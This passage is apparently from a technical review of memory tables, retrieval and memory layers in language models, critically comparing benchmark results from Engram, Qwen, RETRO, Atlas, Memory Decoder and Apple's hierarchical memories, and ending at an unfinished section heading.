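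In wider networks, the table kept its advantage over experts up to a higher ratio of total to active parameters. With 0.28 billion active parameters, it did worse than experts once the total exceeded 30 times the active count, but with 1.3 billion it was still clearly ahead at 50 times. This is encouraging for larger models, but the comparison measured only loss, which is a poor guide to reasoning scores.

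Liu and colleagues also found that the table's signal was about ten times weaker than that of the network's first attention layer, which overwhelmed it. Amplifying the table's signal lowered the loss by 0.02, more than the gain at the bottom of Engram's U-shaped curve. The models are different, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that how a developer attaches a table can matter as much as whether there is one.

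Cheng and colleagues also dropped the fixed budget and attached increasingly large tables, up to about 13 billion parameters, to a three-billion-parameter network. The loss kept falling by roughly the same amount each time the number of rows doubled. This is useful because the tables need almost no arithmetic, but each further improvement of the same size takes twice as many additional parameters as the one before.

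### What the table did to test scores

Cheng and colleagues' main comparison covers the dense model, the mixture of experts and two models with a memory table. All four have the same training text and active parameter count. Engram-27B is the same size as the mixture of experts but has 5.7 billion parameters in its memory table instead of in experts. Engram-40B has a memory table 12.8 billion parameters larger than Engram-27B's. The results table below starts from the mixture of experts' score and gives the points each change added. HumanEval and MBPP are tests of writing short programs.

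| Test | Mixture of experts | Already gained over the dense model | Added by Engram-27B | Added by the larger table in Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.9 | +8.1 | +5.0 | +1.6 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | +22.9 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| MATH | 28.3 | +13.1 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| HumanEval | 37.8 | +11.0 | +3.0 | −2.4 |
| MBPP | 46.6 | +11.2 | +1.6 | −2.0 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | +8.8 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.3 | +7.2 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
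| TriviaQA | 48.8 | +15.8 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | +4.1 | +0.2 | +1.8 |

The gain is 3.0 points on MMLU and 3.4 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. The paper's abstract gives the 3.4 figure as the MMLU gain.

Surprisingly, the table of phrases improved recall very little. Scores rose by 0.2 points on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and places, and rose less on TriviaQA than on GSM8K or MATH. Cheng and colleagues think that the lookup does some of the phrase recognition the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more of the network free for harder steps.

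Some of the individual gains could be luck. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the three-point gain there is the difference between solving 67 problems and solving 62. But Engram-27B beat the mixture of experts on all 27 tests that Cheng and colleagues report, which would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good. However, each design seems to have been trained only once, and a lucky run would raise many scores together, so the 27 wins are much weaker evidence than 27 independent wins would be.

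The table's gains are modest compared with those from the mixture of experts. On GSM8K, the mixture of experts gained 22.9 points and the table added 2.2 more. On MATH, the gains were 13.1 and 2.4. The table did relatively better on BIG-Bench Hard, where it added 5.0 points to a gain of 8.1. Loss on held-out text fell by 0.134 from the dense model to the mixture of experts, and by another 0.012 with the table. The comparison somewhat favors the mixture of experts, which added 22.6 billion parameters while the table added none. A gain of two points with no additional parameters or computation is worth having, but it doesn't make a model equal to one several times larger.

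The absolute scores are also low. Engram-27B solved six in ten of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and less than a third of the competition problems in MATH. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 91.0 and 69.8 on the same tests before any training as an assistant. A table may affect models that score this low differently from models that already solve most of the problems.

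The larger table in Engram-40B had mixed effects. Loss fell by another 0.012, and scores on arithmetic word problems rose in English and, by three points, in other languages. But the MATH score stayed flat and both coding scores fell. Engram-40B solved four fewer HumanEval problems than Engram-27B, and its MBPP score of 46.2 was below the 46.6 of the mixture-of-experts model without a table. The 48% increase in parameters improved these reasoning and coding scores less than the first 5.7 billion had, possibly because of insufficient training.

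The largest gain in something like reasoning came on long texts. On texts of about 32,000 tokens, Cheng and colleagues compared the mixture of experts with the Engram model that matched its loss. The Engram model scored 87.2 against 77.0 on variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments scattered through the text, such as one variable taking the value of another. It scored 97.0 against 84.2 on finding several planted items at once. These gains cannot come from facts stored in the table, because all the necessary information is in the text. The mixture of experts was slightly better at finding a single planted item, with a perfect score against 97.6, and both models failed one version of a task that asks for the most common words in a text.

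### Tables that choose rows by meaning

Engram picks its rows from the exact text of the last few tokens. Memory layers, an older design, pick them from the hidden state, so two differently worded passages can lead to the same row. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes a large version developed at Meta. A memory layer replaces the feed-forward block in a few layers. It works like attention, except that the keys and values are learned parameters and each token reads only the values whose keys best match its query.

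Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow, so each key consists of two halves, each from its own list of 1,024. The two lists combine into about a million keys (1,024 × 1,024), but the network compares its query with only 2,048 half-keys. This takes more arithmetic than Engram's hashing but still very little compared with an ordinary layer.

Berges and colleagues compared a dense network of 1.3 billion parameters with three ways of enlarging it to about 3.5 billion with little extra computation. On TriviaQA, the dense network scored 32.6, a mixture of experts 31.5 and their memory layers 42.9. The matched comparison included no mathematics, and its closest thing to a reasoning test was HotpotQA, where a question requires combining two facts. There the dense network scored 13.9, the mixture of experts 15.2 and the memory layers 16.7, a margin of only 1.5 points over the mixture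 of experts.

The mixture of experts was a weak baseline, too. It had 2.2 billion more parameters than the dense network and still scored lower on TriviaQA, whereas Cheng and colleagues' much larger mixture gained 15.8 points over its dense equivalent. The third enlarged network used PEER, which assembles tiny experts from retrieved rows, and scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, almost the same as memory layers. The result therefore favours fine-grained lookup over a few large experts, but it provides little evidence about how memory compares with a well-built modern mixture.

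Berges and colleagues also added 64 billion memory parameters to an eight-billion-parameter network, which made it nine times as large but left the amount of computation about the same. After a trillion tokens of training, the memory raised scores on MMLU from 59.7 to 63.0, on TriviaQA from 63.6 to 68.2 and on HotpotQA from 25.3 to 26.1. HumanEval rose by 1.8 points, or three problems. MBPP fell by two points, although the paper's introduction lists it among the tests that improved. The larger network gained three to five points on tests of knowledge and almost nothing on tests that require more than recall. The advantage also shrank with training, falling on MMLU from 8.8 points after 200 billion tokens to 3.4 after a trillion.

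A more recent paper, *L³* (2026), reports better results, with its lookup layers beating mixtures of experts of equal size at every size tried. However, its five tests cover common sense and school science, and none requires a calculation.

### The Qwen team's contrary result

The closest thing to a repeat of the Engram experiment comes from the developers of a released model with a table. While designing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Qwen team trained mixtures of experts with different shares of a fixed total in an n-gram table, and removed experts to make room. The design is close to Engram, with several hash functions and a gate that depends on context. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives these results:

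| Share of parameters in the table | Loss | MATH | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.202 | 46.02 | 74.79 | 65.71 | 68.25 |
| 10% | 1.200 | 45.64 | 72.86 | 65.39 | 68.15 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 46.56 | 73.65 | 65.54 | 67.71 |
| 50% | 1.201 | 44.62 | 74.45 | 65.55 | 67.75 |

The loss curve was again U-shaped, with its minimum at 25%, which agrees well with Engram. But the loss fell by only 0.005, and benchmark scores did not consistently improve. With the best split, MATH rose by half a point, GSM8K fell by more than a point, and BIG-Bench Hard, where Engram gained most, fell by 0.2. Performance on text from outside the training collection also hardly changed. In this team's experiments at this size, adding parameters to experts or to table rows worked about equally well.

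Adding the table without removing any experts did improve reasoning. In a separate series, starting from a weaker model, the Qwen team kept all the experts and added a table with 50 times as many rows as the ordinary vocabulary. MATH rose from 32.5 to 37.3, GSM8K from 59.2 to 64.0 and BIG-Bench Hard from 53.4 to 57.6. The table added almost no arithmetic, but it made the model bigger, so these gains do not show that a table is better than experts. They are still a reason for a company with cheap ordinary memory to spare to add one.

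More rows did not improve reasoning further. With four times as many, the loss fell again, from 1.541 to 1.526, but scores dropped back to 35.3 on MATH, 63.0 on GSM8K and 56.2 on BIG-Bench Hard. The score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, kept rising, from 66.9 without a table to 74.9 with the largest. The extra rows seem to have mainly improved knowledge, at least of Chinese.

Training length may explain why the equal-size exchange helped Engram's reasoning and not Qwen's. Engram-27B, with 3.8 billion active parameters, was trained on 262 billion tokens, or about 69 per active parameter. The Qwen team used 300 per active parameter throughout its table experiments. If a table mainly helps a model learn common phrases sooner, a longer run gives a model without one time to catch up. The shrinking MMLU advantage of Meta's memory layers fits that explanation. The designs also differ.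 The Qwen team read its table in one layer, and merging the spellings of tokens brought no consistent gain there, though it was among the most valuable parts of Engram. Training both designs, with and without tables, for several lengths of time on the same data would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment.

### Learning rates and closed gates

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is another possible source of disagreement. A rate that suits a model with a table may work poorly for one without it. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, tested this for Chorus, which shares one set of n-gram tables between the network's input and the attention of many layers. Kocur trained dense networks of 16 to 349 million parameters on Polish text printed before 1918. Tuning the learning rate separately for the networks with and without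 tables shrank the tables' advantage by 34 to 54%.

Adding the table to the 47-million-parameter network, for example, lowered the loss by 0.077 when the versions with and without it used the same initial learning rate, and by 0.049 when each used its best. Even with tables that brought its total to over a billion parameters, a 47-million-parameter network had a higher loss than a plain network of 107 million. Kocur estimates that when the table is about as large as the network, each table parameter replaces at most a third of a network parameter. At equal total size, the plain network therefore has the lower loss, although it needs more arithmetic for each token.

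This doesn't contradict the Engram result, because a dense network uses all of its additional parameters on every token, while a mixture of experts uses only a minority of them. But Cheng and colleagues used the same training settings for every split in their allocation experiment. If the models without a table would have trained better with a different learning rate, some of the dip in the U-shaped curve comes from the settings. Kocur also repeated a number of runs, changing only the random starting point, and the loss varied by up to 0.009, compared with a gap of 0.012 between Engram-27B and its mixture of experts. Models of a few hundred million parameters may well vary more than models of 27 billion, so this variation is a reason to repeat the Engram runs but not to dismiss the result.

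In at least one case, a table had almost no effect. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) built two mixtures of experts that run all of their layers twice for each token, and gave the larger one an n-gram table of 1.77 billion parameters. Over 805 billion tokens of training, the table's gates nearly closed, averaging between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the table after training changed the larger model's loss by less than 0.001, and Vollmer released both models without their tables.

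Vollmer suggests two reasons. The first layers of these networks already combine each token with its last few neighbours, which may make the lookup redundant, and hash collisions may have filled the rows with noise. Neither seems enough on its own. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has layers that combine neighbouring tokens, yet the Qwen team still found a benefit from its table. Engram's tables also have collisions, and its gate is partly there to handle them.

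The gate is a more likely cause. Engram's gate compares the hidden state with the retrieved vector, so it can block a bad row and still admit others. Vollmer's gate compares the hidden state with a learned vector that stays the same whatever the lookup returns, so it cannot single out a bad row. If the rows do slightly more harm than good on average, training will push the gates shut for all of them. The training software also mistakenly used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, from the one Vollmer had configured. The report therefore makes all its conclusions about the design conditional on the optimiser that was used. Vollmer has kept the idea and plans a 50-billion-parameter table for rare facts in the next model, stored outside the graphics card.

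## Can a small model with a large memory match a much bigger one?

Several groups have shown that a small network with a large memory can match a network 20 to 50 times its size on tests of factual recall, but their comparisons include very little hard reasoning. The most striking recent claim is that a 410-million-parameter model with memory beats a 12-billion-parameter one. That claim depends heavily on what counts as memory, because the memory in that system is itself a language model with 6.9 billion parameters.

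### RETRO and Atlas

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, reported that DeepMind's RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. RETRO searches a database of 1.75 trillion tokens and receives each passage it finds together with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. In a smaller version of the model, these continuations alone gave 56% of the total gain, compared with 22% for the matching passages alone.

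The comparison with GPT-3 measured text prediction, not problem solving. Scores were in bits per byte, the average number of binary digits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The test text came from 16 sources in the Pile, an open text collection.

| Text | Plain 7B network | RETRO (7.5B) | GPT-3 (175B) | Gopher (280B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.645 | 0.367 |
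| Old books | 0.803 | 0.400 | 1.163 | 0.652 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.512 |
| Web pages | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.698 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.371 | 1.135 |
| Simple average of all 16 sources | 0.774 | 0.670 | 0.811 | 0.694 |

RETRO beat GPT-3 on 13 of the 16 sources. But the plain network that Borgeaud and colleagues trained as a control, with no database, beat GPT-3 on nine of the 16 and had a better average. A seven-billion-parameter model without any memory therefore matched GPT-3 on this measure, presumably because of better training text. Gopher, a DeepMind model trained on a version of the same text collection as RETRO, is harder to beat. RETRO still beat it on nine sources and on the average, at one thirty-seventh the size.

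The gains vary widely with the type of text. RETRO halved the figure for code and old books, which exist in many copies online, but improved it by about 1% on mathematics exercises. Some of the gain comes from copying, since the database can contain near-duplicates of the test text. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore scored test passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest matches, and RETRO still predicted those better than the control did. On Wikipedia articles written after they had assembled the database, the figure fell from 0.65 to 0.61.

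The database also has to be very large. On a set of ordinary web pages, the 7.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing from a database of four billion tokens, 0.04 from 360 billion, and 0.12 from the full 1.75 trillion. The search index for the full database is 93 terabytes, about 6,000 times the size of the network's parameters at two bytes each.

Atlas (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) is an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that searches web text and Wikipedia for relevant passages and reads them before answering a question. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, it scored 42.4%, against 39.6% for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

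Atlas and PaLM were tested under different conditions. Atlas was fine-tuned on 64 example questions (its parameters were adjusted using them), while PaLM was given examples only in its prompt and had no documents to consult. The choice of documents also affects the score. When Izacard and colleagues replaced the December 2021 edition of Wikipedia with the December 2018 edition, which dates from about when people typed the test queries, Atlas's score rose from 41.3 to 45.1, a gain larger than its lead over PaLM.

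A fairer comparison lets both models look things up. Other researchers had given Gopher 50 passages from Google Search for each question, and its best score was 38.4. With the same 15 examples and 50 passages per question, Atlas scored 38.7. Gopher did about as well as Atlas on this test, despite having 25 times as many parameters.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the result was the opposite. With five examples per subject, Atlas scored 47.9%, ahead of GPT-3 at 43.9% but far behind DeepMind's Chinchilla at 67.5%, which has 70 billion parameters and retrieves no documents. If blind guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, Atlas reached 0.31 and Chinchilla 0.57. In the science and mathematics subjects, Atlas scored 38.8% and Chinchilla 55.0%. Fine-tuning Atlas on 95,000 more questions raised its overall score to 66.0%, still below Chinchilla's.

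Retrieval did help on MMLU. Atlas scored 43.4, while an equally large network without retrieval scored 36.1 under the same scoring method. The gain seems to come mostly from recall, though. A version of Atlas fine-tuned on all subjects together got 77% of questions right when the text of the correct answer appeared more than 15 times in the retrieved passages, and 55% when it did not appear at all.

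### Training a network to imitate a search

RETRO and Atlas both need to search a text collection while they answer. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed this need in *Memory Decoder* by training a second network to predict what the search would have found.

They start from a kNN store, which pairs a trained model's internal vectors with the tokens that came next. For each position in the training text, software finds the nearest stored vectors, leaving out the position itself. Each neighbour votes for the token that followed it, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

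λᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

Here dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the text reads "Napoleon was born in", and τ is 1. Two neighbours at distance 1 continue with "Ajaccio" and one at distance 2 continues with "Corsica". The weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the search gives "Ajaccio" a probability of 0.84 and "Corsica" 0.16.

The memory network sees only the text, never the neighbours, and learns to produce the same probabilities. Its training loss is

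L = β · KL(p_search ‖ p_mem) + (1 − β) · (−log p_mem(x))

where x is the token that really came next, β is 0.5, and KL measures how far the memory's probabilities are from those of the search. The KL term equals −Σ p_search(y) log p_mem(y) plus a quantity that training cannot change. The whole loss therefore amounts to ordinary next-token training against a blended target, half the real next token and half the votes of the neighbours. In the Napoleon example, if the text did continue with "Ajaccio", the target is 0.92 for "Ajaccio" and 0.08 for "Corsica". A memory network is in this sense an ordinary language model that trains on softened answers.

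When the system runs, software takes the weighted average of the two networks' predictions:

p_final = (1 − α) · p_base + α · p_mem

If the base model gives "Ajaccio" a probability of 0.10, the memory gives it 0.70 and α is 0.8, the mixture gives it 0.58. The mixture uses only the base model at α = 0 and only the memory at α = 1.

Cao and colleagues tried this on a small scale, measuring perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). On Wikipedia text, a 124-million-parameter memory lowered the perplexity of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model from 18.29 to 12.25, while further training of the whole GPT-2 model on the same text reached only 12.78. For the largest GPT-2, further training did better, reaching 10.16 compared with 10.93 for the memory. So even at this scale, the memory helped the smaller models most. In a speed test, a 1.5-billion-parameter base with a half-billion-parameter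 memory took 1.28 times as long as the base alone, while a live kNN search took 2.17 times as long.

Wei and colleagues scaled this up in July 2026 using Pythia, a family of open research models from 2023 that share one training recipe. They ran the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia over 207 billion tokens, compressed the stored vectors from 4,096 numbers to 256, and split the index across many graphics cards because an ordinary search pipeline could not handle that many entries. They then trained general-purpose memories of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. Even the smallest memory benefits indirectly from a larger network, because it learned from neighbours found with the 6.9-billion-parameter model's vectors.

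### What the 410-million-parameter headline contains

Pythia-410M averaged 29.86 on 17 tests by itself and 37.34 with the 6.9-billion-parameter memory. Pythia-12B averaged 37.24. Wei and colleagues describe this as beating the larger model with 39% fewer total parameters, and their count is correct, since 0.41 + 6.9 = 7.31 billion. Shortening the result to "a 410M model beats a 12B model" is misleading because it omits the memory, which makes the full system about 18 times as large as the 410M model alone.

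The memory also starts from Pythia-6.9B, an already trained model, and runs on every token. Plain Pythia-6.9B, with no memory training and no small partner, averages 36.30, which is 6.44 points above Pythia-410M. The memory adds 7.48 points to Pythia-410M, so the new method gains about one point over running Pythia-6.9B alone.

| Base model | Alone | With the 6.9B memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
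| 410M | 29.86 | 37.34 | 7.48 |
| 1.4B | 32.76 | 37.32 | 4.56 |
| 2.8B | 33.89 | 37.56 | 3.67 |
| 6.9B | 36.30 | 37.79 | 1.49 |

Making the base model 17 times larger changes the final score by 0.45 points (second-to-last column), so the memory network seems to account for nearly all of that score, whichever base model it is paired with. The shrinking gain in the last column therefore probably doesn't mean that memory matters less to bigger models.

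The mixing weights support the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues choose the weight α separately for each test, using validation questions where a test has them. With a 6.9-billion-parameter base and an equally large memory, α is 1.00 on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the harder half of a school science test, so the system uses only its memory on those three. On LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles, α is 0 and the system uses only the base model. The plain 12-billion-parameter model has no such weight to tune.

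Counting training compute narrows the advantage further. At six operations per parameter per token, training Pythia-12B took about 2.2 × 10²² operations. The memory was trained on 300 billion tokens and then on another 300 billion. Together with the small base model, that took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, or 18% more than Pythia-12B, not counting the search. This estimate assumes that the memory started from the finished Pythia-6.9B.

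None of the 17 tests is dedicated to mathematics or programming, although some MMLU questions are mathematical. LogiQA comes closest to pure reasoning, and every model in the main comparison, with or without memory, scored between 21.7% and 23.0% on it, slightly below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Scores were also around chance on MMLU (23.8% to 27.0%) and GPQA (24.1% to 27.9%). This is a known weakness of the Pythia family, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, according to *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 release note from the American nonprofit research institute Ai2.

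The results are odder still on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains an invented claim. The model has to reply yes or no, so random guessing would score 50%, yet all the models score between 40.5 and 45.8. At the largest size, the memory raises the score by 4.06 points, from 40.53 to 44.59, which is still below chance. Replies that contain both words or neither count as wrong, so the gain may only mean that more replies were in the right format.

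Wei and colleagues stress that memory improved 47 of 51 combinations of test and model size. One of the 47 is LogiQA at 2.8 billion parameters, which rose from 21.66 to 21.97 with α at 0. At that setting the memory has no influence on the result, so the 0.31 points must be variation between two runs of the same test. The headline lead is about as thin, at 0.10 on a 17-test average, or 1.7 points in total. Each correct answer on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, adds 0.8 points, so two more there would nearly account for the lead.

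The memory improves recall. When both networks had 6.9 billion parameters, the one with memory scored 25.58 on TriviaQA, against 22.21 for the one without, and 11.78 against 8.97 on HotpotQA. The average gain on a set of 13 tests held when the prompts included worked examples. The largest single gain, from 8.30 to 17.11 on TriviaQA at 2.8 billion parameters, is less impressive than it looks, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model without memory had scored below the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

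### An ordinary network in place of the memory

Averaging two networks' predictions often helps, whatever the second network is. To measure how much the memory's special training adds, Wei and colleagues replaced the memory with a network of the same size, trained in the ordinary way on the same text with the same number of operations. They tested this with memories specialised in biology and law, attached to models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

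| Test and base model | Base alone | With ordinary 1.7B network | With 1.7B memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 1.7B base | 5.39 | 13.00 | 23.21 |
| Biology, 8B base | 4.82 | 11.31 | 20.02 |
| Law, 1.7B base | 26.86 | 29.10 | 30.78 |
| Law, 8B base | 32.67 | 37.98 | 41.91 |

The ordinary network accounts for 43% of the gain in biology and 57% in law. The rest comes from imitating search, so the method has some effect. But the general-purpose memories, on which the headline result depends, have no equivalent control. Pythia-6.9B, trained in the ordinary way for a further 300 billion tokens and mixed with Pythia-410M, might also have reached 37 points.

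The benefit of the special training appears to be better memorisation. Given the start of a biology training example, the memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, against 42.4% for an ordinarily trained network. Given an example with a four-word span hidden, it recovered the span in 56.5% of cases, against 22.6% for the ordinary network.

Averages can also mislead when comparing models with specialised memories. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a memory of equal size averages 29.48 over biology, law and finance, beating plain Qwen3-14B at 27.90. Its lead comes entirely from biology, where it scores 23.21 to the larger model's 4.01. Plain Qwen3-14B wins on law, 35.45 to 30.78, and on finance, 44.25 to 34.45. The biology memory was trained on text from the same collection as the biology test, whose answers have to follow particular formats that a large general model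 can easily miss without examples.

### Converting a gain into an equivalent size

A score is more informative when reported with the size of the plain model that would get the same score. The usual way to estimate that size assumes that, between two plain models of the same family, scores rise linearly with the logarithm of size, so each doubling adds about the same number of points.

Take the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia with a memory of equal size, which averages 34.36. Plain Pythia-2.8B averages 33.89 and plain Pythia-6.9B averages 36.30. The score therefore lies (34.36 − 33.89) / (36.30 − 33.89) = 0.195 of the way from one to the other. On a logarithmic scale, that corresponds to

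2.8 × (6.9 / 2.8)^0.195 ≈ 3.3 billion parameters.

The system has 2.8 billion parameters in total and performs like a plain model with 3.3 billion, about a fifth more. The same calculation for the other pairings gives mixed results. The last two scores are higher than the largest plain model's, so their equivalent sizes are extrapolated beyond 12 billion parameters and are rougher estimates.

| System | Total parameters | Average score | Equivalent size | Equivalent size divided by total |
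|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B + 1.4B memory | 2.8 billion | 34.36 | 3.3 billion | 1.2 |
| 2.8B + 2.8B memory | 5.6 billion | 35.49 | 5.1 billion | 0.9 |
| 410M + 6.9B memory | 7.3 billion | 37.34 | about 12.7 billion | 1.7 |
| 6.9B + 6.9B memory | 13.8 billion | 37.79 | about 16.6 billion | 1.2 |

A plain model of the same total size would have done slightly better than the second system. The third is the most efficient, and Wei and colleagues reasonably conclude that a developer should put most of the parameters in the memory. They estimate that the best pairings need 32 to 42% fewer parameters than a plain model with the same score, which would be a useful saving. The base and the memory can also run at the same time on separate chips, which is harder to do with a single large network. But the saving is a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, far below 29, the ratio of 12 billion to 410 million.

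Small errors in score change these equivalent sizes a lot, because Pythia's scores rise slowly with parameter count. Going from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters adds only 4.5 points to the average. An error of half a point changes the equivalent size by about 20% in the middle of the range and by about a third at the top. The slow rise also makes a gain of a point or two look large, since that is the difference between a model and one nearly twice its size.

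### A database against Llama 2

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) compares a 382-million-parameter network with Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The smaller network is one of the database models described earlier, which look up facts as entries such as (Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio). The comparison uses FactScore, which measures the share of statements in a generated biography that a trusted source supports; T-REx, in which the model completes factual sentences; and a version of PopQA with questions about obscure people and things.

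| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 382M network | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| 382M network with database | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The small network comes within about two points of Llama 2 on the first two tests and beats both Llamas by more than 20 points on the third. A database should help most with obscure facts, because they rarely appear in training data often enough for a network to learn them.

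The test suits the small network very well. It trained only on Wikipedia, its database consists of facts extracted from the same articles, and the T-REx sentences also come from Wikipedia, whereas the Llama models also have to store knowledge from other sources. Larger models were also needed to build the database. OpenAI's GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on those annotations, extracted the facts from the entire collection. The small network's count of 382 million parameters doesn't include these models, although a developer has to do the extraction only once.

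With the database switched off, FactScore falls from 31.9 to 12.8 and T-REx from 58.1 to 38.5, both below the plain network's scores, so the facts are stored outside the weights. If removing facts freed capacity for other skills, the small network should have beaten the plain network on tests of general language understanding, but Zhao and colleagues found the two level on five such tests. This is only weak evidence against the crowding-out idea, because they describe the tests as a sanity check and networks this small may have little skill that removing facts could free up.

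### Apple's parameters on demand

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) built a memory made of parameters that are loaded by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion training documents into 16 groups by similarity, then split each group into 16 and repeated this until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the bottom. In their main design for the smallest network, each group in the top three levels has its own block of parameters, with larger blocks for broader topics.

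A small separate network computes a vector for each question, and software picks the closest group at each level, for example science, then chemistry, then the elements. It then loads one block per level, and these blocks widen the main network's feed-forward layers. The block sizes are in the ratio 256 to 64 to 16, so a question uses 256 + 64 + 16 = 336 units out of the bank's 16 × 256 + 256 × 64 + 4,096 × 16 = 86,016, or about 0.4%. For a 160-million-parameter network, that means loading 18 million parameters out of 4.6 billion. Engram fetches rows for every token, but this network keeps the same blocks for the whole answer, so most of the bank can stay on slow storage.

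Pouransari and colleagues group their tests by how much each test relies on specific facts. The specific-knowledge group includes TriviaQA, Natural Questions and school science. The common-knowledge group is mostly reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage, and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

| System | Parameters in use | Parameters stored | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
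|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 160M | 160 million | 160 million | 34.1 | 45.9 |
| 160M with one fixed block | 178 million | 178 million | 35.7 | 47.9 |
| 160M with fetched blocks | 178 million | 4.8 billion | 40.3 | 48.7 |
| Plain 410M | 410 million | 410 million | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Plain 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion | 49.7 | 61.2 |

The second row is a good control because it uses a generic block of the same size, trained alongside the others, that does not depend on the question. Choosing the right blocks therefore adds 4.6 points on specific knowledge but only 0.8 on common knowledge. Longer training does not explain the result either. When Pouransari and colleagues doubled the training of a plain 410-million-parameter network, it gained 0.2 points on specific knowledge, while the same network with a memory bank gained 5.0.

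On the same logarithmic scale as before, the system, with 178 million parameters in use, performs like a plain network of about 380 million parameters on specific knowledge and about 240 million on common knowledge. The abstract bases its claim that the system performs like a plain network more than twice its size on this comparison. The claim holds when only the parameters in use are counted. The system stores 4.8 billion parameters in all, more than three times as many as the plain 1.4-billion-parameter network, which scores 9.4 points higher on specific knowledge and 12.5 points higher on common knowledge.

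Apple's memory bank uses cheap storage to reduce the fast memory and arithmetic the model needs, which makes sense on a phone. Memory Decoder reduces the total parameter count but has to run its whole memory on every token, so it makes little sense on a phone.

The memory bank compares well with text retrieval. With no worked examples in the prompt, the plain 160-million-parameter network scored 32.8 on specific knowledge. Adding Wikipedia passages raised the score to 35.0 and increased computation by 70%. Adding blocks fetched from the memory bank raised it to 38.4 and increased computation by only 11%. The blocks also raised common-knowledge scores, which the passages slightly lowered. With the 410-million-parameter network, combining passages and blocks scored 45.7, higher than either alone.

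The memory bank greatly improves recall of rare facts. For the elements that its training text mentioned least, a 1.4-billion-parameter network gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time without the bank and 83% with it. Accuracy drops sharply when the relevant part of the bank is unavailable. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth cut the 410-million-parameter network's atomic-number accuracy from 70% to 20%. When Pouransari and colleagues added banks to three finished models from other developers, specific-knowledge scores rose by about four points for each model. Common-knowledge scores fell for two of them, by 1.8 points for a small Qwen and 1.3 for a small Llama. They leave improvements in reasoning to future work.

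### Olmicro as a newer yardstick

Pythia models do no better than chance on the hardest tests, so it would be hard to detect whether a memory improved their reasoning. Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is a possible replacement. It is a family of five open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same three-stage recipe. Even the smallest scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions.

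Olmicro's scores also rise much faster with size than Pythia's. On Ai2's own collection of tests, which includes mathematics and coding, the average climbs from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest, nearly nine points per doubling. Pythia gains about one and a half points per doubling on its 17 tests, though points on the two sets of tests are not interchangeable. A steeper curve makes estimates of equivalent size more reliable, because an error in the score changes the estimate less. On the Olmicro curve, a half-point error changes it by about 4%. Ai2 also found that a line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that interpolating between sizes is safe.

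The curve reflects both size and training data, because the larger models also trained on more text, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. A memory would therefore have to beat the combined effect of more parameters and more data. Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate versions of the models, which developers can use to hold another factor equal, such as training loss.

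Olmicro's model sizes allow a direct test of the Memory Decoder claim. The 1.4-billion-parameter model and a memory of the same size would together have 2.8 billion parameters, almost the same as the largest plain model. A third system that replaced the memory with an ordinarily trained network would separate the effect of the memory's special training from the effect of running two networks.

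## Does a store of facts help a model reason, or only know more?

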